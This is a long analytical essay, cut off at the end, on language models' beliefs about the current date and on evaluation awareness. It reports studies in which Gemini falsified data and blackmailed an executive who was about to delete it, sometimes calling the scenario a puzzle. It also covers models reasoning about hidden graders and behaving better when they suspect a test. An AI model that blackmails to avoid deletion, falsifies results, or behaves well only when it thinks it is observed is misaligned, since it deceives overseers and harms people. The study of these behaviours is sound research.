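A model that believes its material is staged needs a further assumption to conclude that it is being tested. Researchers are an obvious explanation for fake documents, because the model's training text describes many experiments that use them on language models. But the model could also take the material for ordinary fiction. Gemini 3 treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction, which people also give to models for reasons other than testing.

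An outdated sense of the present can also lead a model to mistake a test for real use. Suppose a safety test gives the model the inbox of an invented company, in which the newest email is from March 2024. A model that believes it is 2024 will find nothing odd about the dates, but one that knows it is June 2026 may suspect a test because the company has received no email for over two years.

| | Model believes it is 2024 | Model knows it is June 2026 |
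|---|---|---|
| Real request with documents from June 2026 | Looks staged | Looks ordinary |
| Test with documents from March 2024 | Looks ordinary | Looks old or artificial |

If both effects are strong, a model with the wrong date could flag real requests as possible tests more often than it flags actual tests. To use invented numbers, it might flag 40% of real requests and 20% of tests. Correcting the date might change these rates to 5% and 50%, so the model would raise fewer false alarms in daily use and recognise more old tests.

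### What people saw in Gemini 3

Most of the evidence for this link comes from a few people who used Gemini 3 and read its reasoning. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* collects several of their reports from November 2025. In one, Blair says the model often gave a chance of more than 99% that it was in a simulated environment, and often became more confident of this after searching the web to check. Another user, Williawa, reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions with the coding tool Cursor, and sometimes doubted the search results too.

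Blair also gave Gemini casual coding tasks that required no search and asked it to estimate the chance that it was being evaluated. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports answers ranging from 10% to 65%.

This was an informal exercise. Blair used her own conversations and a lightly summarised version of the model's reasoning. The report gives no count of conversations, no results for other models on the same prompts, and no version of the same request with an older date. Asking the model for the probability that it was being evaluated may have raised its estimate, and the wide range of answers suggests the estimate isn't a stable belief. A simulated environment is also not quite the same as an evaluation.

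The coding tasks are awkward for the theory that the date is to blame. They apparently contained no surprising news, yet the model still gave up to 65%. This fits Blair's own explanation, too much training on evaluations, better. In that case the suspicion comes first and makes documents from 2026 look staged, so the causal arrow between the date and the suspected test points the other way. (Google DeepMind's result for responses that mention simulations counts somewhat against this.)

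Jeff Kaufman's examples from February 2026 show the proposed steps more clearly. In his example about *The Charlie Kirk Show*, Gemini's trace moved from the idea that the news was implausible to the idea that the search results were simulated, and then to the idea of being in a test. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026, the trace in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* contained the phrase "a specific testing mode might be active". Kaufman had not asked about tests in either case, so the idea came from the model.

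Even so, a reasoning trace is text the model produces, and it may not describe what caused the answer. The model might be generally inclined to treat situations as tests, and then mention the date because it is a convenient reason.

### Newer models and their system cards

Other developers have found growing suspicion of tests without any mention of dates. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examines a stage of training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to improve the abilities of its model o3. This stage included no alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), yet the share of alignment test runs in which the model's reasoning identified such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

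On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero. But a broader habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. In one scenario, the model considered whether hidden tests would check its code. This somewhat supports Blair's idea that training on graded tasks makes a model look for graders, although o3 is a different model and nobody reported that it doubted the date.

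Such reasoning is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared tests with real traffic. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. The newer model showed suspicion of being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The conversations were older than the newer model's release, so material that is a few months old doesn't seem to cause much suspicion by itself.

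Developers now also cover the subject in system cards, the reports they publish about their models' tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A forum post, *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, names the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

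An unofficial summary called *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to a change in how the model reasons about tests. A count of such remarks can therefore rise because a model's style has changed.

### Detecting, saying and acting

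A model can register that something looks like a test, say so, and behave differently because of it. The 2026 studies of open models measured these three responses separately and found that each was a poor predictor of the others.

Heidari and colleagues looked for internal detection in six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". With *h* for a model's activation at the last token, they computed

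*v* = average over the pairs of (*h*(real user) − *h*(evaluator))

and scaled *v* to length one. The score of a new prompt is *h* · *v*, and a low score means that the model's activation resembles the ones for an evaluator. At the best layer of every model, this score separated real conversations from the questions of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

The models rarely put such a suspicion into words. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies from each model to questions from the same benchmark. A second model rated each reply from 0 (no sign of suspicion) to 3 (the model adapted its behaviour to a suspected test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies received a 0. Prompts with a more test-like internal score were hardly more likely to lead to stated suspicion, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

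That figure is weaker evidence against *v* than it seems. If only 5% of replies contain any suspicion, nearly all the ratings are tied at zero, so even a perfect internal detector could reach a correlation of only about 0.38. A comparison with random directions is better evidence. In four of the six models, a random direction in the activations predicted the spoken suspicion better than *v* did. But *v* does have some influence, since pushing the activations towards the evaluator side in four of the models raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

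In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify 500 of Needham's chat transcripts. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while Needham's human reviewers scored 0.819. Training a base model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 0.07.

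Some of this test detection came from recognizing layout. In another dataset, test questions and real requests each appeared in both benchmark format and casual wording. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it had been treating anything that looked like a benchmark as a test. A model that reacts to unfamiliar dates might similarly be mistaking them for signs of a test.

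Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and changed only the framing. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models behaved well only because they suspected a test, mentioning a grader should have lowered compliance and saying the situation was real should have raised it. Perhaps models are more careful whenever the prompt suggests that their answer matters.

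Across the whole study, only one of 15 correlations between different measures was significant. Models that were better at telling tests from real use tended to be less resistant to changes in framing. So even if a wrong date raised one measure, such as remarks about testing, that would not establish that it also changes what the model does.

### The missing experiment

Two studies have changed only the date in a prompt. In one, Zahran and colleagues found that a new date switches some answers between right and wrong. They also reproduced jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) on Llama 3.2 3B, and 15–32% of these failed when they changed one plausible date to another. Suspicion of being tested could explain this, but they didn't measure it, and a model this small may simply be sensitive to any change in the prompt.

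*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. Between a model's best and worst date, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics, but these differences looked like noise. A date that helped one model helped another about half the time, as expected by chance, and the typical correlation between accuracy and how late in the year the date fell was 0.02. This doesn't rule out an effect of suspicion of being tested, because the questions had nothing to do with time and no date was later than 2024.

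No experiment seems to have varied only the date and measured whether a model believes it is being tested. So far, the claim that an outdated sense of the present affects this belief is based on reasoning traces, nearly all of them from Gemini.

A suitable experiment would start with a few hundred ordinary requests, such as checking an invoice or summarising a report. Researchers would write two versions of each document, one that fits November 2024 and one that fits June 2026, with the same length and format. The model would receive each version twice, once with the true date in the system prompt and once with no date. A third version would contain an oddity unrelated to time, such as an invoice in an unusual currency, to separate the effect of the date from the effect of oddities in general.

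The researchers would count how often the model mentions testing unprompted in its reasoning, read an internal score like that of Heidari and colleagues, and record whether the model did the task properly. They would ask the model directly about testing only in separate copies of the conversation, so that the question couldn't influence the other measures. If the proposed link is right, the 2026 documents should cause more suspicion than the 2024 ones, and the gap should shrink when the model accepts the true date.

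Getting a model to accept the correct date is difficult, since Gemini had the right date in its prompt and took it as further evidence of a test. The date study by Google DeepMind suggests a way around this, because it produced copies of one model with and without date disbelief. Researchers could give both kinds of copy the same tasks, some dated 2026 and some undated. If the disbelieving copies suspected a test only in the dated tasks, their disbelief in the date would be the likely cause. If they were more suspicious than the other copies in every task, the training had probably taught them a general distrust. However, the Gemini responses that teach the disbelief may also mention tests, in which case the training would also teach the copies to suspect tests.

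### Does suspicion make a model behave better or worse?

People usually assume that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, and Fan and colleagues found strong support for this. They gave 17 models requests for forbidden content inside a role-play jailbreak and began each model's reasoning with a fixed statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe replies rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

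Besides changing the model's belief about its situation, the inserted text may have made its safety rules more salient, since it mentioned evaluation. But studies that suppress a model's suspicion of being tested support the same conclusion. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the summary of a talk by Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

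Google DeepMind's 2026 research update *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* describes an exception to this pattern. The researchers ran Gemini in three kinds of contrived situation. In one, it can reach a target by falsifying data. In another, it has 15 tries to guess a number from unreliable hints, but the answer is in a file it could open. In the last, it learns that an executive who is about to delete it is having an affair, so it could resort to blackmail. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether Gemini had clearly recognised that the situation was contrived. In the runs where it had, Gemini acted unethically almost as often as it did across all runs.

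Gemini acted unethically less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it believed it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one run, it called the blackmail scenario "a classic puzzle setup", with blackmail as the solution. In another, it identified an ethics test but manipulated the data anyway and called the puzzle clever.

The researchers don't claim that these beliefs caused the behaviour. A model that is going to cheat anyway might call the situation a game to justify it. They think this explanation is unlikely, because most such tests score only what a model does, not its excuses. That argument seems weaker for a model whose training rewarded reasoning that led to a successful result, since such reasoning could become a habit even if the model isn't trying to impress a reader.

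Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 handled the same scenarios as intended, so not all models react as Gemini did. But the kind of suspicion matters for a model that assumes an old date. When Gemini rejects a date, its reasoning traces mostly describe the situation as a simulation, fiction or a test of how well it handles hypothetical news. These beliefs resemble the ones that accompanied worse behaviour in Google DeepMind's scenarios. If the resemblance holds, a false belief about the date could make Gemini less careful with a real user's data. The known traces can't show whether this happens, because questions about the news offer little opportunity to do harm.

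#### Why test results can mislead in either direction

Let *s* be the share of conversations in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those conversations, and *b* its rate in the others. The overall rate is then

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

A test and real use can give different results only because *s* differs. The table shows this for two invented models that suspect a test in 80% of actual tests. In the last column, a wrong date makes them also suspect a test in 40% of real conversations.

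| Model | *a* | *b* | Rate in tests | Real use, *s* = 1% | Real use, *s* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful when suspicious | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Less careful when suspicious | 20% | 5% | 17% | 5.2% | 11% |

Tests make the first model look safer than it is and the second look more dangerous than it is. Google DeepMind likewise concludes that such a test may not give even an upper or a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use.

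There is also evidence that suspicion can grow with little effect on behaviour. OpenAI tested o3 in a scenario where it had to give a safety board a copy of its earlier survey answers and could falsify them to look less power-seeking. During training, o3 reasoned more about oversight and rewards, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. This evidence suggests that the effect of suspecting a test depends on the model and the task, so a result for one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

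If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, as in the first row of the table, correcting its date could make it behave worse in real use. Readers of Kaufman's post joked about this, and one suggested in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* keeping the world so weird that an AI always assumes it is in a test and behaves well. But such good behaviour depends on a mistake. It could end as soon as a user or a search result convinced the model of the correct date, and the developer would have no warning from its tests.

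### Correcting the date is not hiding the test

Telling a model the correct date and hiding a test from it can both make it less likely to suspect a test, so the two are easy to confuse. Correcting the date replaces a false belief with a true one, and the model can still conclude from other clues that it is being tested. Hiding a test discourages a true belief, for example by making the scenario more realistic or by altering the model's activations so that it no longer represents the situation as a test.

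Evaluators have reasons to hide tests from models. A developer can truthfully state the current date in every conversation, including tests, but can't do the same with "this is not a test". That sentence would be false during tests, and a model that learned of this would have reason to distrust it everywhere. If the developer left the sentence out only during tests, its absence would reveal the test.

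The two aims can conflict. A model that knows it is June 2026 notices that the inbox is stale, so a correct date makes some tests easier to recognise. An evaluator could tell the model that it is March 2024 to make the inbox look ordinary, but the test would then measure how the model behaves with a false belief about the date, which it may not have when people use it. Changing the emails' dates to June 2026 solves the problem without giving the model a false date, although someone has to update them each time the test runs.

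## Estimating the date from indirect evidence

An evaluator can keep the dates in a test inbox current, but many real conversations contain no date at all. A model can still estimate it. It knows roughly where its training text ends, and that text also describes how long earlier models took to reach the public and how long people went on using them. The estimate is a sum:

today = *M* + *C* + *D* + *S*

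*M* is the latest month the model can describe well, and *C* is a correction for the thin coverage of the months just before the training data ends. *D* is the delay from the end of the data to the model's release, and *S* is the time from release to the conversation. If *M* is October 2024 for the bookkeeper's model, the true values of *C*, *D* and *S* on 15 June 2026 are 1, 6 and 13 months. The model can't look these values up, so it has to estimate a range for each.

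Any error in *M* shifts the estimate by the same amount. *M* should be the latest month the model knows well on any subject, because good knowledge of even one subject shows that the data reach that far. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives that model's cutoff as March 2026 but says that its knowledge in some domains stops at January 2025. Starting from the earlier date would make the estimate 14 months too early. A model's own answer about its cutoff can be even less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's answer is September 2021, and adding the 19 months from the example below gives April 2023, more than two years before OpenAI released it.

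### Release delays

The cutoffs in this table come from developers' pages, including Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Most of the release dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software comes out and when support for it ends.

| Model | Training data end | Released | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 |
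| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 |

Not counting the limited-access Mythos versions, Anthropic released 15 Claude models between September 2025 and November 2026. Their delays ranged from 2 to 6 months, with a median of 3.

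Paleka and colleagues noticed in 2025 that training cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. For the 23 models whose reported cutoffs Pęzik and colleagues list, most of them from 2024 and 2025, the median delay between cutoff and release is 7 months, and the middle half of the delays range from 4 to 12 months. That range is reasonable for the bookkeeper's model, but 2 to 6 months is a better estimate for a current Claude model. A model's training text mostly describes older systems, so it may not reflect the shorter delays.

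The same 23 models give a rough idea of *C*. The last measured drop in a model's knowledge of the news comes a median of 3 months before the reported cutoff. For nine of the models, many of them small, the gap is more than 4 months, so a range of 0 to 4 months is somewhat narrow.

### How long people use a model

Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date for its new models at one year after release and, in *Model deprecations*, promises customers at least 60 days' notice. Its 2025 models have rarely lasted much longer than a year. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 ran for 12 months, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for 13, and Sonnet 4.5 for 14. Older models lasted longer, up to 25 months for Claude Haiku 3.

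OpenAI keeps its main models for longer. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, after 21 months. GPT-4 lasted 43 months, according to endoflife.date.

The earliest retirement date listed for a model is a poor forecast of the real one. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google later set the retirement for 1 June. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026 and was still running in late November. Open-weight models can stay in use indefinitely, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it.

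A conversation can fall anywhere in a model's service life. If *L* is the length of that life and people use the model equally throughout, the average time since release is

E[*L*²] / (2 × E[*L*]),

where E means the average over possible lengths. For lives spread evenly between 12 and 24 months this is 336/36, or 9.3 months. A flat range of 0 to 18 months for *S* has nearly the same average, 9, and is simpler to work with. In practice many users move to newer models early, which would make the average shorter.

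### A worked example

The bookkeeper's model starts from October 2024 and treats every value within each range as equally likely. A uniform distribution from *a* to *b* has a variance of (*b* − *a*)²/12, and the variances add if the three quantities are independent.

| Part | Range in months | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, *C* | 0–4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Release delay, *D* | 4–12 | 8 | 5.3 |
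| Time since release, *S* | 0–18 | 9 | 27.0 |
| Total | 4–34 | 19 | 33.7 |

Nineteen months after October 2024 is May 2026, one month before the true date. The standard deviation is √33.7, or 5.8 months. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution, the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from about October 2025 to December 2026. That gives probabilities of 22% for 2025, 68% for 2026 and 10% for 2027. Adding the three flat ranges without the normal approximation gives 25%, 64% and 11%.

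Time since release accounts for 80% of the variance, so even with an exact release date, the estimate's standard deviation would fall only to 5.2 months. Without clues to the current date, the estimate stays the same throughout the model's service, so it will be too late at first and too early by the end.

Other reasonable assumptions move the result by several months.

| Assumptions | Mean | Standard deviation | Best guess from October 2024 |
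|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 months | 5.8 | May 2026 |
| Correction of 0–8 months | 21 months | 6.1 | July 2026 |
| Use falls steadily to zero over 18 months | 16 months | 5.0 | February 2026 |
| Recent Claude figures: delay 2–6, time since release 0–14 | 13 months | 4.4 | November 2025 |

The last row uses the wrong generation of models for this cutoff, and its best guess is seven months too early. Its figures would be right for a Claude model trained on data up to June 2026.

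### Updating on clues

Most conversations contain some evidence about the date. The most useful kind sets an earliest possible date, because a genuine record of an event can't exist before the event happens.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Newest date in the user's files | The present is no earlier | Typing errors, planned dates, sample documents |
| A model name in code such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | The present is no earlier than 29 September 2025 | The code may be years old |
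| An AI model or software version the model has never read about | The present is later than the training text | The name may be obscure or invented |
| Newest event in search results | The present is probably soon after it | The search may have missed newer pages |

Before reading the invoice dated 1 June 2026, the model gave a 47% probability that the current date was 1 June 2026 or later, so the invoice's date is only weak evidence of a typing error. It would be much stronger evidence for a model that was nearly certain it was 2024. Firms usually check invoices soon after receiving them. Suppose the age of an invoice when someone asks for a check follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 months, so that each extra month of age reduces the probability by the same proportion. Combining this distribution with the model's earlier estimate, which was a normal distribution, rules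 out every date before 1 June and moves the best guess to about 20 July 2026. That is five weeks later than the true date, but the standard deviation falls from nearly six months to less than two.

The latest event a web page reports as having happened is a better clue to the current date than the date printed at the top. Paleka and colleagues found a search result dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October of that year. Sites update pages without changing the date, and they put new comments and advertisements beside old articles. This newer material makes it harder for researchers to hide the future from a forecasting model, but it helps a model work out the date.

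#### Why old documents are weak evidence

People ask about old documents all the time, so a contract from March 2023 is almost as likely to turn up in 2026 as in 2025. Suppose the contracts that people upload are on average 24 months old, again with an exponential distribution, so that each extra month of age makes an upload about 4% less likely. The contract then moves the best guess earlier by

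variance / average age = 33.7 / 24 ≈ 1.4 months,

from the middle of May 2026 to early April. A contract from 2015 would move it by the same 1.4 months, because the calculation depends on how fast the probability falls with age and not on the age itself.

Ten old contracts would not move the date estimate by 14 months either. The bookkeeper wants to sort ten years of contracts, so she would upload old ones whatever the year. The newest contract in the folder is the useful one, since a firm that has signed contracts for ten years has probably signed one recently.

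A lack of recent material can also help a model estimate the date, depending on where the material is missing. If the model searches for AI news and finds nothing after June 2026, the current date is probably not much later than that. It can infer very little from a single spreadsheet with no dates after June.

### What to answer

If a user asks the bookkeeper's model what year it is and the model has no clues, a good answer would be that it is probably 2026, that 2025 is possible, and that it has no calendar to check. If the model refused to guess, the user wouldn't learn that 2026 is about three times as likely as any other year. Answering 2024 would be worse, because the earliest possible date under the assumptions above is February 2025.

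A model often needs the date to answer a question that doesn't ask for it. Suppose tax thresholds change every January and the bookkeeper asks for the current one. The model assigns a 78% probability to the date being in 2026 or later, so the threshold it remembers from October 2024 has probably changed at least twice. It should search for the current threshold, or at least say that its figure is from 2024. If she wants a date on a signed letter, an estimate isn't good enough and the model should ask her for the date.

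Mentioning uncertainty about the date in every reply can become tiresome. The uncertainty matters only when the plausible dates lead to different advice. A model doesn't need to mention the year when adding up the figures on an invoice, for example.

### Expecting newer and stronger AI

A model can estimate the number of newer AI systems in the same way. The training text of the bookkeeper's model could have included reports of six new Claude releases from its final year, counting both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's estimate of the time since that text ended is about 17 months, the average of *D* + *S*. At six releases a year, there would be eight or nine newer Claude models. The actual number on 15 June 2026 was 13, according to endoflife.date. The estimate is too low, but it is much closer than assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still the newest.

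The model can also estimate whether a product it knows is still available. If Claude models stay available for between 12 and 24 months, one released in October 2024 has a 57% chance of having been retired by mid-May 2026. The model should therefore warn the bookkeeper that the product may no longer be available and suggest that she check the developer's current list.

To estimate how capable current AI systems are, a model must estimate how much time has passed since its training cutoff and how fast progress has been. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, it should expect a gain of about 22 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 from uncertainty about the date alone. If it assumes the slower pace from before reasoning models, it will underestimate the gain. A sensible correction is to treat every record in the training text as a minimum, and read "no system can pass this test" as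 "no system had passed it by late 2024".

A language model is newer than the systems described in its training text, and its developer usually aimed to improve on them. Those systems' failures are therefore poor evidence that it can't do a task. But it might be a small, cheap model that is weaker than the best of them, so it shouldn't assume that it is the strongest.

### Scoring the estimates

To test how well a model estimates dates, a researcher needs a score that rewards honest probabilities. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A perfect score is zero, and lower scores are worse. If the year is 2026, a model that gave 2026 a probability of 68% scores ln 0.68 = −0.39. A model that gave 97% to 2024 and 1% each to 2025, 2026 and 2027 scores ln 0.01 = −4.61.

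The log score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what it really thinks. Suppose the probabilities of 22%, 68% and 10% are correct, but a second model exaggerates them to 3%, 95% and 2%. When the year is 2026, the second model does better. On average, though, the honest model scores

0.22 × ln 0.22 + 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.10 × ln 0.10 = −0.83,

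and the exaggerating one scores −1.20. Counting only how often each model names the right year would miss the difference, because both name 2026.

#### Do the intervals contain the truth?

Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the true date falls inside the stated interval, and it should be about 80% for 80% intervals. The next table applies the worked example's assumptions to five real models. *M* comes from the last drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured, and conversations are assumed to be spread evenly over each model's time in service.

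| Model | *M* | Best guess | In service | Time inside 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Aug 2023 | Mar 2025 | Mar 2024 – Jan 2026 | 68% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | May 2025 | Aug 2024 – Jan 2027 | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | Mar 2024 | Oct 2025 | Jun 2024 – Oct 2025 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Jun 2024 | Jan 2026 | Feb 2025 – Jun 2026 | 75% |
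| Claude Sonnet 4 | Dec 2024 | Jul 2026 | May 2025 – Jun 2026 | 50% |

On average, the intervals contain the true date 58% of the time, so intervals from this one set of assumptions are too narrow. When the true date fell outside the interval, it was usually too early for the Claude and Gemini models. For GPT-4o it was usually too late, because OpenAI kept that model in service for so long. A model that knows its developer could use that company's own delays and service lives, and one that doesn't should widen its interval.

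Even so, the best guess would have given the right year for an average of 46% of the time in service, compared with 8% for *M*. All of that 8% fell in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first six months.

An estimate can have good coverage without being useful. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who the favourites are. A model could likewise reach 80% coverage by giving the same wide interval in every conversation, even one that contains an invoice dated June 2026. The log score would penalise the model for not using the invoice, which is a reason to report it alongside coverage.

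#### Testing more than one date

If every test conversation takes place in June 2026, a model that always answers "June 2026" with complete confidence gets a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues describe the general problem with an invented contest in which a hidden coin toss biases a long series of other coins towards heads or tails. An honest forecaster, who gives each coin a 50% chance of heads, scores −0.69 per toss either way. A gambler who bets on one bias scores −0.64 when right and −0.87 when wrong. Gamblers do worse on average, but if several enter, one of them will probably win. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters from several separate starting dates, so that one lucky bet can't decide the result.

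Researchers could test date estimation by giving a model the same requests with files, software versions and news from different months, say every three months from the model's release to two years later. Some requests should contain no clues, to test the model's starting estimate, and some should contain only old documents. Older models are easier to test over a full service life, because testing newer ones would require invented news for future months, which a model might recognise as fake. Scoring would be simpler than for ordinary forecasts, because the researchers choose the date and the right answer is not in dispute.

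No published benchmark appears to collect a model's probabilities for the current date. Google DeepMind's 800 prompts test whether a model doubts a date it is given, and van Adrichem and colleagues recorded the single year a model gives. CutoffBench, which Pęzik and colleagues describe as using sports results and financial data, tests where a model's knowledge ends. ForecastBench collects probabilities, but for future events. A test of how well models estimate today's date could use scoring methods from forecasting and dated questions from the cutoff benchmarks.

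## Correcting a model's beliefs about the present and itself

The easiest way to correct a model is to add a line of text. If the bookkeeper's software supplier writes "Today's date is 15 June 2026" in the system prompt, her model no longer has to estimate the date from an invoice. A search tool requires more resources, since every query takes time and computing power. Training requires the most, and for most models only the developer can do it.

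### Lines in the system prompt

Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, but the model was still in service in November 2026, so its system prompt has a lot to correct. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes a version from 9 November that gives the model its name, the current date and time, and the month in which its reliable knowledge ends. This version also lists Anthropic's newest models and describes Haiku 4.5 as part of an earlier generation.

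The date and the cutoff work best together. A model given both can work out that its knowledge is 21 months old, while a model given only the date must rely on its own estimate of its cutoff, which can be years too early. The list of models corrects only a small part of what the model believes about AI, because it includes little about what the new models can do or about other companies.

Putting a model's name or a year in its prompt clearly changes what the model states. GPT-4o reliably named itself only where a prompt apparently gave its name. Van Adrichem and colleagues' small model stated the year in its prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

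Developers face a trade-off when choosing which cutoff to state. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025 but tells it to rely on its knowledge only up to January. The earlier date protects users from errors caused by thin training data about the last months. It may also lead the model to deny knowing about events covered in its training data, since GPT-4o's answer about the meeting between Biden and Xi changed with the cutoff in its prompt.

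A prompt can also tell a model how to respond when a user mentions events after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3.5 시스템 프롬프트* (2024), the Korean edition of an older prompt page, told that model never to imply that such events were unverified or rumours. The 2026 prompts for Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 tell the models neither to confirm nor to deny later claims that they can't check, and to point the user to web search. Either rule would stop a model from telling a user that real news is false, but a user who reports real news gets a noncommittal reply.

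A general rule may not be enough when a model's older training text strongly supports a false belief. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic had to state in Opus 4.6's system prompt that Donald Trump was president. The model was trained on text about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, and without that line it would deny that he was in office. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has newer knowledge, but kept it for Haiku 4.5. Developers can correct individual facts this way only after someone notices the mistake.

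The prompt for Opus 4.7 also addresses false denials of ability. Willison quotes an instruction requiring the model to call a tool-search function before telling a user that it can't access something, such as a calendar or files. This is safer than a written list of tools because the search checks what is available in that conversation. The search can't help with the bookkeeper's other question, how many contracts the model would file correctly.

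#### Missing and outdated lines

Anthropic's published prompts apply only to its own apps. A company that builds a product on the API has to write these lines itself. If it forgets, the model has no information about the current date and perhaps none about its own name.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers sample wording that tells a model it is Claude, that Anthropic made it, and which version it is (Opus 5.5 in the sample). A second sample gives the exact model name to use in code, which should stop a coding agent from inserting a retired one. If a developer pastes in either sample and later switches to a newer model, the prompt will still contain the old name. It is safer to have software fill in the name from the same setting that selects the model.

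Dates have the same problem. Tabbit reproduces Google's template for Gemini 3 Flash, which contains the line "Remember it is 2026 this year" and gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Tabbit adds that the application should update the year when it runs. If a program doesn't do this, the line will become false on 1 January 2027. An outdated line can do more harm than a missing one, as Karpathy may have found when Gemini 3 rejected the correct date.

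Even developers leave their own prompts unchanged for months. On 2 September, Willison (2026) found two versions of the prompt on the page for Haiku 4.5, and the newer one was from 18 January. That version couldn't have mentioned Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

A correct date can also become outdated during a conversation. Anthropic's apps supply the date at the start, so if the bookkeeper opens a conversation on Friday and continues it on Monday, it may still contain Friday's date. For very long conversations, Anthropic suggests adding reminders to the user's messages or supplying fresh context through tools. Software could supply the current date in the same ways. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results suggest this would work, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged elapsed time well when its record contained timestamps.

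Users can switch models partway through a conversation, so Anthropic tells Fable 5 that earlier messages giving another name or cutoff may be accurate. A safeguard can also redirect a request to another model without the user choosing it, so Anthropic warns Opus 5 that its user may have selected one of the Fable models. In that case, if Opus 5 gives its name correctly, the name will differ from the one the user selected.

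### Can a prompt move a model back in time?

Researchers who test forecasting would like to tell a model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and have it predict 2019 without using anything it learned from later text. Testing whether this works also shows how much a statement about time affects a model's other answers.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote two prompts that set an earlier knowledge cutoff and tested them on three kinds of question. The 675 factual questions ask directly about things that changed, such as who is president. The 303 questions about words ask for older meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The 689 questions about consequences never mention the event the model is supposed to forget. With a cutoff of 2018, one asks in which year Tokyo hosted the Olympics. The right answer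 is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the games to 2021.

On average, the three main models succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the word questions and 19.2% of the questions about consequences. The table shows results with one of the prompts for two of these models and for two reasoning models that Gao and colleagues tested separately.

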